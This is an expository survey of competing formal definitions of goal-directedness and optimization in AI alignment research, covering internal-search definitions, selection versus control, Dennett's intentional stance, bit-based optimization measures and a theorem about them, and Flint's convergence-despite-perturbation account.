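# Competing formal definitions of goal-directedness and what their disagreement shows

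## Optimizers, agents and goal-directed systems

People call chess players, hunting cats and guided missiles goal-directed because their behaviour seems organised around bringing about an outcome. Several researchers, most of them in AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend), have tried to define this idea exactly. One proposal measures optimization in bits. Others identify systems that converge on a small set of states despite disturbance, use Bayesian statistics to compare two descriptions of the same behaviour, test whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, or score how well a goal predicts what a system does. These proposals give different results for some of the same systems.

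Alignment researchers want a definition of goal-directedness because an important argument for AI risk covers only systems that pursue goals. Katja Grace's short version, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, is that AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at attaining them, so people face a serious risk to the extent that the systems' goals might differ from their own. Anyone who wants to know whether the argument covers a particular system, or who hopes to build a capable system it doesn't cover, has to know what counts as pursuing a goal.

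*Defining optimization*, a short statement of a research problem in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), traces the danger of powerful AI to its ability to strongly optimize its environment, but acknowledges that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. People tend to feel that they "know it when they see it". Even with a definition, telling whether a given machine meets it would be a separate problem, and may require approximations or assumptions about the machine.

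### Three notions, with an example of each

Alignment writing often uses "optimizer", "agent" and "goal-directed system" interchangeably. Each term has examples that fit neither of the others, though examples of a goal-directed system that is neither an optimizer nor an agent are somewhat contrived.

An optimizer is a process or system that pushes outcomes up some ranking, whether or not it represents that ranking anywhere. Natural selection is an optimizer because it raises the reproductive fitness of organisms over many generations. But it has no boundary separating it from an environment, it selects no actions, and future outcomes play no part in it. Descendants of the organisms that left more offspring become more common in the next generation.

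An agent is a system that selects actions and is distinct from the environment it acts on. A robot that uses a random number generator to choose its movements fits this description, even though the movements aren't directed toward any goal.

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour is organised around bringing about an outcome, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a crowd in a burning theatre might press toward the one exit they know, which has jammed. The goal of getting out explains the crowd's movement, but pressing toward the exit may let fewer people out than aimless milling would, so the crowd is not much of an optimizer. It is also not clearly an agent, because no single system selects its actions. A critic could say that only the individuals have a goal. The example separates goal-directed systems from optimizers and agents only because the crowd fails and its boundary as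 a system is unclear, which suggests that the three notions overlap considerably.

Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness in 2021 and could not order the notions neatly either. Some writers define goal-directed systems by their internal workings, and usually assume that such a system is an optimizer, meaning that it searches through options for the best one. Others define them by behaviour and include a thermostat, which does no search. So neither class contains the other, unless one rejects one of these approaches. Widening "optimization" to cover any system that reliably settles into a small set of states does not help much, because the wider class excludes a system that pursues a goal incompetently but includes a growing tree, which lacks much of what people expect of a goal.

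They found a large but imperfect overlap with agency, partly because the word means different things in different fields. They cite an account by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in which an agent must define its own boundary, actively modulate its exchange with its surroundings, and do so under norms that arise from the system itself. A program that optimizes a function fixed by its designers would fail the last condition, yet AI textbooks routinely call such programs agents. Usage is just as unsettled within AI. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, points to two papers on "agents" from the same conference, one about language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, the other about learners that play hide-and-seek. Bent's proposed definition, which would exclude the random robot, requires an agent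 to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, an up-to-date representation of that environment, and goal-directed behaviour, which for Bent includes planning in several steps.

### Search, selection and control

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal mechanism. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function, a scoring rule explicitly represented within the system. The algorithm that trains a neural network qualifies because it searches for parameter settings that give low error. So does a planning program that predicts the result of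 each plan and picks the best.

On this view, good results alone do not make a system an optimizer, because the system must also run a search itself. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer searched among possible tools. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier generally does no optimizing itself. Most organisms, on this view, merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans also run their own searches, which is how they came to do things that make no sense by evolution's standard, such as deciding not to have children.

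Defining an optimizer by its internal workings could help predict how it will behave in new surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training programs to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. One program might learn to head for doors and another for red things. They would behave the same way in the training mazes, but differently in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. If a program contains an objective and computes its actions from it, it should keep pursuing that objective in new surroundings. It is uncertain how far this reasoning holds, because Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search comes with coherent objectives, and admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

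Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought the definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control*, he divides optimizers into two clusters, selection and control. His main example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate solution and gets a score for it. It can try any candidate, trying one doesn't change the value of the others, and only the final output matters. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steering and flies only once. Each correction affects both the result and which corrections remain possible.

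The split matters for measuring optimization, because a measurement needs something to compare the result with. For annealing, the candidates and their scores are explicit, so one can compare the output with a candidate drawn at random. For the missile, the comparison is with flights that never took place, so whoever makes the measurement has to decide what else could have happened, what an unguided flight would look like, and which ranking of outcomes to attribute to a device that may not contain one.

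Demski then considers five cases between the inert and the agent-like. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses, acts and corrects. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but one can imagine a similar device in which no single part does. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat with no visible target inside. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going but probably steers by formula, though Demski says he isn't sure about actual missiles. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well, move by move, and it does so by searching through many moves. Only the chess program clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski suspects that something agent-like begins earlier in the series, and that a powerful plant-like controller could go badly wrong without planning anything.

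Demski did not manage to draw a sharp line between selection and control, and three possible criteria all have counterexamples. The first is that selection has perfect feedback on every option, but a thermostat with perfect readings is still a controller, and some search algorithms work from noisy scores. The second is that early choices in selection leave later options unchanged. This also holds in the multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, but every pull costs or pays real money and Demski classes the problem as control. The third is that only the end result counts in selection, whereas each step counts in control. Natural selection is plainly selection, yet it happens live, so each step counts. Demski ends by allowing that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. For example,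 a chess program can be analysed as control when one looks at how it does against an opponent, and as selection when one looks at its search.

### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches goal-directedness through how we predict what a system will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several strategies for doing this. From the physical stance, one finds out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring. The method fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, because the clock then no longer works as designed.

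The third strategy, the intentional stance, is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. The predictions are often loose. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and someone using the intentional stance can identify those half-dozen but not which one the player will choose. Narrowing the options this far is still very informative, and it requires no knowledge of the player's brain or circuits.

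Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if people can reliably predict much of its behaviour by taking the intentional stance. He applies the stance to people, most other mammals, clams and, in a more limited way, thermostats. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that people can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Hubinger and colleagues look at a system's internals, so the two approaches will disagree about a thermostat. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies Dennett's view to AI safety and recommends that people debate how much sense it makes to consider a given system an agent on the information they have, rather than whether future systems will "be agents". Dennett himself insisted that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact.

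Dennett holds that the intentional stance is justified when it predicts well, but he gives no measure of how well it must predict. He doesn't specify how many errors are too many, or how to weigh accuracy against the effort of predicting.

### The trivial-goal problem

Dennett saw that his strategy of predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires might work on everything. For example, if we assume that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, we will always correctly predict that it stays put. If this makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one.

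A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, it might assign 1 to a room between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 to a room at any other temperature. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A simple thermostat's policy is to switch the heater on with probability 1 when the room is below 20 degrees, and off with probability 1 otherwise.

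Utility functions came into the debate through coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will end up worse off by its own standards. Someone who would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana and a third to swap the banana for an apple ends up with the original apple, three pennies poorer. These arguments lead to the conclusion that a rational agent acts to maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It may seem to follow that a very intelligent AI, having no such exploitable inconsistencies, would maximise expected utility and therefore single-mindedly pursue some goal.

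Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, blocks the last step with a construction that others had used before. Take any policy whatever. Let h be the history of the world so far and a an action, and set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

U gives 1 point for each step that follows the policy, which is the most any step can yield, and 0 for a step that departs from it. The policy therefore maximises U, and the same construction works for any policy. (If a departure could prolong the run and so earn more points later, U must also give no points after the first departure.) For example, a creature that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards those twitches. As Hubinger and colleagues remark, the corresponding function for a bottle cap is the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

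The trivial-goal problem is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so a definition of goal-directedness has to specify which functions count. Shah disputes the inference from intelligence alone to goal-directedness. He does not conclude that future AI will lack goals, and he treats separately the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

One way to narrow the definition is to admit only utility functions over states of the world, which rules out Shah's construction because it scores histories and actions. This also rules out some ordinary aims, such as keeping a promise, because whether a person has kept one depends on earlier events that the present state may not show. Another way is to require the function to be simple. A utility function that copies out an entire behaviour is about as long as a mechanical description of that behaviour, so it offers no shorter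 explanation. Dennett similarly answers that the intentional stance adds no predictive power for the lectern, because everybody already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Hubinger and colleagues instead count only an objective that the system itself contains and uses.

### Five tests for a definition

Shimi, Campolo and Collman gathered the intuitions that recur in the literature and turned them into tests for any proposed definition:

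1. The possible goals must be a restricted set of utility functions, or something other than utility functions. The set of all of them will not do.
2. The definition should come with a way of explaining systems by their goals, and the advantage of such explanations over mechanical ones, in accuracy and in effort, should grow with goal-directedness.
3. Generalization should increase with goal-directedness: the system's behaviour should adapt when its environment changes.
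4. The timescale of the goals should increase with goal-directedness.
5. A minimal ability to reach the goal should be enough, while efficiency in moving toward it should increase with goal-directedness.

The third has a long history in psychology, where researchers contrast habits with goal-directed behaviour, which is more flexible but takes more mental effort. The fourth belongs mostly to alignment. Few people outside the field would call a cat chasing a mouse less goal-directed because it looks no further than the next minute, but alignment researchers care about long horizons because many of their worries concern plans with distant consequences. The first half of the fifth means that a poor chess player may want to win as much as a strong one. The second half is more open to dispute. A quantilizer, a proposed AI design that picks at random from the best few per cent of actions instead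 of taking the very best, gives up efficiency by design, and it would be odd to say that it has also given up some of its goal.

The three reviewers drew these five tests from other people's writing and did not endorse them all. One objection to this procedure is that if the definition is meant to serve an argument about dangerous AI, perhaps one should look for a definition that makes the argument valid, and give up the argument if there is none. The reply is that it would be extremely hard to show that no such definition exists, whereas a definition that fits common intuitions at least makes the argument definite enough to assess. However, a definition could pass all five tests and still leave the argument invalid.

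### Some mathematics

The formal definitions use a few mathematical ideas, which a single heater can illustrate. Suppose a box on the wall turns the heater on or off once an hour for three hours, and only one of the eight possible sequences, on-off-on, keeps the room comfortable throughout.

A baseline is the distribution over outcomes or actions that we compare a system's performance with. If the baseline is a box that flips a fair coin every hour, each sequence of three flips has probability 1/8, and success also has probability 1/8.

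Logarithms turn such probabilities into amounts that can be added. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so an outcome with probability 1/8 counts as −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Two independent outcomes of this kind together have probability 1/64 and count as 6 bits. Natural logarithms, which use the base e ≈ 2.718, give the same quantity in nats, so 3 bits is about 2.08 nats.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is the average of −log₂ p over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. If a thermostat always turns the heater on when the room is cold, its action in a cold room has an entropy of zero.

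Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1. Suppose the box is either a thermostat that always produces the right sequence or a coin-flipper, with prior probability 1/2 each, and the observed sequence is on-off-on. The products are 1/2 × 1 for the thermostat and 1/2 × 1/8 for the coin-flipper, so the probability of a thermostat rises to 8/9. If its prior had been 1 in 100, the same observation would have raised it to only about 7 per cent.

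A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here the dial and the present temperature each have an arrow to the heater, and the heater has an arrow to the later temperature. The graph shows what would change if someone set one of these by hand. Forcing the heater on makes the room warmer later but does not move the dial, while turning the dial can change both the heater and the later temperature.

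Researchers have used these tools to turn one informal idea into several exact definitions, and the definitions disagree. The disagreement can be interpreted in three ways. Goal-directedness may be a single concept that nobody has yet defined well. It may be several legitimate concepts that share a name. Or it may be inherently vague, in which case no exact definition will settle the disputed cases.

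## Optimization measured in bits

The oldest of the formal proposals measures how hard a result would have been to match by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, began from the thought that anyone who knows what a powerful mind prefers will expect the world to end up in a state that ranks high by those preferences. To put a number on this, rank the possible outcomes, find the share of the baseline that is at least as good as the outcome attained, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

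OP(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

Here x is the outcome attained, p is the baseline and OP is optimization power. Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline. The best has a probability of 1/1,024 and scores 10 bits. The second best scores 9 bits because two outcomes are at least that good. An outcome halfway up the ranking scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the probabilities soon become tiny. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

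If an action has uncertain results, its score is the average of their scores. Even a random draw from the 1,024 outcomes averages about 1.4 bits, because no draw can score below 0 and some score much higher.

### What the score leaves out

The score uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three equally likely outcomes gets 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out that an AI's solution could therefore be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case the AI is nothing to fear. One reply in the discussion is that such a problem leaves little room for improvement. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and a hundred further bits can add at most 0.01. This reply defends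 the measure, but it also implies that a large number of bits need not mean a large benefit or harm.

The score also doesn't depend on how the outcome came about. If one button produces the best possible world and another, equally easy to press, produces a taco, pressing the first earns a vastly higher score. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For instances chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, both solutions earn the same number of bits, although nobody knows a fast general method for the second. Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he called "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Robust Constraint*, a set of undated notes, reproduces a passage in which he suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power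 divided by the resources used.

The formula also doesn't refer to a system, only to a ranking, a baseline and an outcome. Suppose a container holds two gases, one in each half, and we rank its states by entropy. As the gases mix, the state moves up the ranking, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) remarks that no part of the container is responsible. Credit is hard to assign even when there is an obvious machine. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue optimized once, by writing the program, but the program has to find good moves again in every game.

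Yudkowsky therefore added the criterion that we should speak of an optimizer only if that hypothesis shortens the total description of what happens. This addresses the trivial-goal problem in the same way as requiring a utility function to be simple. Suppose a coin is flipped 30 times, and we posit a mind that wanted the exact jumbled sequence that came up. The score alone would not rule out this mind, since it achieved 30 bits of optimization. The added criterion does rule it out, because saying what the mind wanted also takes about 30 bits, so positing it doesn't shorten the description.

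He also took a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer is present, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this inference can fail. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though the chance of doing at least that well without an optimizer is only 1/1,024. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the actual outcome both with and without an optimizer, but the score gives only the probability of doing at least this well without one.

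### The choice of baseline

Suppose someone builds a robot to tidy a room. If the builder is almost sure the room would otherwise stay untidy, the baseline might give a tidy room a probability of 1/2,048, and the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If a flatmate would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the robot scores 1 bit for the same work. If the baseline is a random arrangement of twenty objects, each with 32 possible places of which one is right, a tidy room has probability 1/32²⁰, or 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the robot scores 100 bits. If the baseline gives a tidy room zero probability, the score is infinite.

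Padding the list of outcomes has a similar effect. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. If each outcome counts equally, anything that "prefers" the laws of physics to hold scores as a very strong optimizer.

Yudkowsky meant the baseline to describe what would happen without any optimization, but it is hard to say what that involves. Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asked how to construct the world without the optimizer, and whether the optimizer's matter would still be there. *Robust Constraint* adds that a baseline for a system that includes the agent already contains the agent's effects. Imagining the room without the robot also requires having already picked out the robot, so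 the measure can be used to score a known optimizer but not to detect an unknown one.

In the comments on the 2023 review, Garrett Baker objected that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised, so for that observer nothing would be an optimizer. A reply used the example of the tidying robot, whose 11 bits come from a comparison with a room that has no robot in it. Learning how the robot works therefore leaves the score unchanged, while becoming more certain that the room would have stayed untidy raises it. One could also make the comparison by experiment instead of imagining it, by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only once. I find no fault with this answer for robots, but the experiment can't be done for natural selection, because nobody can rerun the history of life without it.

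### In search of a theory like Shannon's

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication turned "information" from a vague word into something researchers could measure in bits in almost any setting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether optimization could have a similar theory, and looks for a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β. A measure of optimization should not depend on which version we use. An adaptation of a formula that Altair tentatively suggested in 2012 divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. Under this formula, a rise from 10 to 20 scores 1, but the same rise scores 0.09 if we add 100 to every utility.

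One alternative in the review measures each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upward, and asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

This measure is unaffected by α and β. It was meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score when that outcome is almost as good as the best, but the second best always scores 0 because the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum. The best outcome can also score low. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, it accounts for 10/11 of the total and scores only 0.14 bits.

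The review rejects the formula for another reason, which is that the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. Add an impossible outcome worth −1,000 to the example and the best outcome's score rises to 1.58 bits. (The review claims that such additions can make the score arbitrarily low. In fact they push it toward Yudkowsky's original score, here log₂ 3, but the sensitivity is real.)

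John Wentworth converts a utility function u into a probability distribution, m(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y), which gives preferred outcomes higher probability. In Shannon's theory, the ideal code for an outcome of probability m(x) has length −log₂ m(x), which here equals a constant minus u(x). Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising expected code length. The equivalence is exact, but each bit saved is just one unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits an action saves without changing anyone's preferences.

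*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) gives a further reason to doubt the analogy with information. It shows that in a simplified world consisting of one tape of bits, a single bit of observation can make arbitrarily many bits of optimization possible.

### Seven conditions and what follows from them

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to the review, sets out what a good measure should satisfy. Let p be the baseline distribution over a finite set of outcomes, q the distribution that some action produces, and E_q[u] the average utility under q. A measure OP(p, q, u) should meet these conditions:

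1. Continuity: OP has no jumps as p, q and u vary.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0. The unit of utility does not matter.
3. Invariance under translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every β. The zero of utility does not matter.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q[u] = E_p[u].
5. Strict monotonicity: if E_q[u] > E_r[u], then OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u). Higher expected utility means a higher score.
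6. Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ between 0 and 1. A gamble between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird". It should offer insights that are hard to get from utility functions directly, and it should not be brittle in the way that the impossible outcome exposed.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the second, third and sixth. Some of the failures appear in an example with three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the 3 scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between 0 and 4 has a lower expected utility, 2, but scores 0.79 bits, which violates strict monotonicity. The baseline scores 0.72 bits when it should score 0. Continuity fails because the best outcome's score drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58 as soon as the second-best outcome's utility reaches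 4.

The main theorem is that any measure satisfying the first six conditions is a rescaled gain in expected utility. The proof has four steps.

Every distribution q is a mixture of distributions that each put all their probability on one outcome. By convex-linearity, OP(p, q, u) is therefore the average of v(x) under q, where v(x) is the score for achieving outcome x with certainty.

Second, when p and u are fixed, v assigns a number to each outcome, so v is itself a utility function, and OP(p, q, u) = E_q[v]. The two invariance conditions ensure that v stays the same if we change the unit or zero point of u.

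Third, by strict monotonicity, E_q[v] ranks distributions in the same order as E_q[u]. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that rank all distributions the same way differ only in scale and zero point, so v = cu + d with c > 0.

Fourth, the baseline must score 0, which fixes d = −cE_p[u]. Hence

OP(p, q, u) = c(E_q[u] − E_p[u]),

where c may depend on p and u but not on q. Conversely, any formula of this kind meets the six conditions if c varies continuously and cancels the unit of u.

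The six conditions contradict one another if u may be constant, meaning that every outcome is equally good. The second condition implies that scaling u down toward zero does not change the score. The fourth requires a constant u to score 0, so by continuity every score is 0, which violates the fifth. Excluding constant utility functions removes the contradiction, because setting c to 1 divided by the difference between the highest and lowest utilities then satisfies all six conditions.

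The impossibility therefore concerns the seventh condition, which is informal. *Optimisation Measures* presents the theorem as moderately strong evidence, and allows that a cleverly chosen c might still give something interesting. One candidate had already appeared in the comments on the earlier review. It measures how many standard deviations the action's expected utility is above the baseline's. If the baseline averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, an action that averages 70 scores 2. This measure is usable and has the required form wherever the baseline's utilities vary, but few people would call it a new theory of optimization.

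### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping convex-linearity. His idea uses a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever its goal, and credits the action with the least disturbance that would have achieved an equally good result. *Optimisation Measures* measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/r(x)), which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. For an action that raises expected utility,

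OP(p, q, u) = the minimum of D(p‖r) over all r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u].

An action that turns the world upside down for a slight gain earns no credit for the wasted upheaval.

Suppose success and failure are equally likely under the baseline. Raising the chance of success to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits, and raising it to 7/8 instead scores 0.60 bits. The second increase is 1.5 times the first, but its score is nearly three times as high, so the measure is not convex-linear. Certain success scores infinitely many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit. Swapping p and r in the divergence would also give 1 bit for certain success, and the post allows for other notions of disturbance.

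For an action that lowers expected utility, the score is minus the least disturbance needed to get back to a result at least as good as the baseline, or −min D(q‖r) over all r with E_r[u] ≥ E_p[u]. *Optimisation Measures* claims that the combined measure satisfies the first five conditions, but this is wrong for losses. For example, if outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 and the baseline averages 1, an action that yields them with probabilities 0.45, 0.55 and 0 averages 0.55 and scores −0.45. An action with probabilities 0.75, 0 and 0.25 averages only 0.5 but scores about −0.19. The worse action has the higher score, so strict monotonicity fails. A footnote in the post suggests a different measure for cases of deliberate harm, based on the least disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as badly. Using it for all losses would restore strict monotonicity, because it depends on the action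 only through its expected utility.

### Whether to accept the conditions

Strict monotonicity is a strong demand because, for a given baseline and utility function, any measure that satisfies it ranks actions exactly as expected utility does. Such a measure could still add information when used to compare agents with different goals, but it isn't clear how their scores should compare. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task. Perhaps they should score the same because they are equally capable, or the first should score higher because it succeeds.

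Another commenter, on the sequel, used an example to argue against strict monotonicity and the zero condition. Someone who wants to maximise expected income can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. It is odd to conclude that the robbery takes less optimization power. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. Both intuitions seem reasonable to me, but the first is about how hard a result is to achieve, and the second is about how much good it does. The theorem applies only to measures of the second kind.

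Altair rejects the conditions because he holds that optimization is movement up an ordering and has nothing to do with utility functions, which agents need because they have to choose between gambles. On this view, Yudkowsky's measure was never meant to satisfy conditions about expected utility, so it is not a flaw that it fails them.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* answers that an ordering is inadequate under uncertainty. Suppose agent A achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best half the time, while agent B achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ordering alone doesn't determine which agent optimizes more. One could score each outcome in bits against a baseline, perhaps the results of a reference agent that does nothing, and average the scores. But that amounts to maximizing a numerical reward, which requires more than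 an ordering.

The reward also depends on the baseline. If there are four outcomes and the baseline makes them equally likely, A averages 1.2 bits and B 1.0. If the baseline gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.39, from best to worst, A still averages 1.2 bits but B averages 1.7. B now counts as the stronger optimizer, although the agents' behavior and the ranking of outcomes haven't changed.

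## Optimizing systems that converge despite disturbance

Scores in bits depend on the choice of baseline. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses how a system's state changes, rather than how improbable the outcome is, to define optimization. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had taken a similar approach in biology. In Flint's sense, an optimizing system tends toward a small set of states from a wide range of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way. A jackpot scores many bits for a player who wanted the money, but the lottery is not an optimizing system in this sense because it has no tendency to produce the same winner if someone shakes the drum again.

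The definition has four parts:

- The configuration space contains every arrangement the system could be in.
- The target configuration set contains the arrangements toward which the system tends.
- The basin of attraction is a larger set of arrangements, from any of which the system tends toward the target set.
- Perturbations are changes that someone or something makes while the process is running. The tendency has to survive at least some of them.

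Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x, calculates the slope of (x² − 2)² at x, moves x slightly downhill, and repeats. With a first guess of 1 and steps of 0.001 times the slope, the second guess is 1.004, and later guesses climb toward 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess during the run, the next step starts to correct the error and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed their data mid-run.

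Flint says the first guess can be any number, but some guesses fail. A guess of −1 leads to −√2 rather than √2, a guess of 0 stays where it is because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 30 makes the program produce ever larger numbers. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, which allows every basin of attraction to have an edge.

### How it differs from an attractor

A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule for how the state changes. Write φ_t(x) for the state that the system reaches after time t if it starts at x. Flint's definition then asks for a basin B and a target set T inside it, with T small compared with B, such that

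φ_t(x) approaches T as t grows, for every x in B.

A disturbance at time s replaces φ_s(x) with another state y. If y is in B, the system still moves toward T. If y is outside B, the system may go anywhere, and Flint says the optimizing system has died.

Mathematicians call a set like T an attractor, and Flint describes the two concepts as very close. A reviewer of the essay went further and called the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still in its basin must still tend toward the target. The reviewer is right about a single perturbation, but under repeated perturbations a system can stay in its basin forever without reaching the target. For example, builders will never finish a house if someone removes each night the walls they put up that day.

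Flint adds two requirements to the mathematics. The target must be small relative to the basin, and the system must include both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. For the square-root program, the configurations are therefore arrangements of the computer's atoms, not just values of x. If the system were x alone, whatever changes x would be outside it.

### Houses, balls, satellites and trees

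Suppose we seal a team of builders in a chamber with materials, food, power, a blueprint and a reason to build. The chamber's contents tend toward a configuration that includes a finished house. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Scrambling the chamber's atoms would leave no builders to finish the house, so the basin of attraction is limited here too.

A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone moves or pushes it on the way. A system that includes a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can also cope with a barrier across the slope. Flint sees a continuous gradient between these two systems, so optimization comes in degrees.

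A satellite in orbit fails the test because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. (Later in the essay Flint lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states onto which a system settles. This is a slip, because neighbouring orbits do not converge.)

Flint also excludes balls bouncing around a billiard table, since moving one of them changes where they come to rest. This exclusion is harder to justify, because if a configuration includes the balls' velocities, every starting configuration leads to the small set in which no ball is moving, even if someone moves a ball along the way. The table fails to count as an optimizing system only if we ignore velocities or require the balls to stop in particular places.

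Of Flint's examples, the tree best separates his concept from agency. He imagines a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil and one tree. The targets are the configurations in which the tree has reached its full size, and the basin contains every configuration with a viable tree or seed. The tree keeps growing if it loses leaves or branches, and many species sprout again from a stump. Yet the region can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it doesn't drive this one to grow. DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer, but every cell has a copy, and a copy does nothing without the cell's machinery and the rest of the tree.

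### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, had argued against definitions that say a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. One of his counterexamples, which came from Abram Demski, was a bottle cap. Water is far more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap on it, so under these definitions the cap optimizes for water in the bottle, which Filan thought was plainly wrong.

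Yudkowsky's added criterion already excludes the cap, which is easy to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan therefore added the liver, which is hard to describe in mechanical terms. A person without a working liver could not earn money, and it is hard to imagine a liver that would raise its owner's bank balance much further, but nobody thinks that livers optimize bank balances. Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, ideally so that one could tell from a program's code whether it optimizes, without running it.

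Flint classifies both examples without examining their internal structure. The capped bottle is not an optimizing system because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If a water molecule gets out, it has no tendency to go back. A rock on a beach is not an optimizing system either, because its molecules stay together but would not reassemble if separated.

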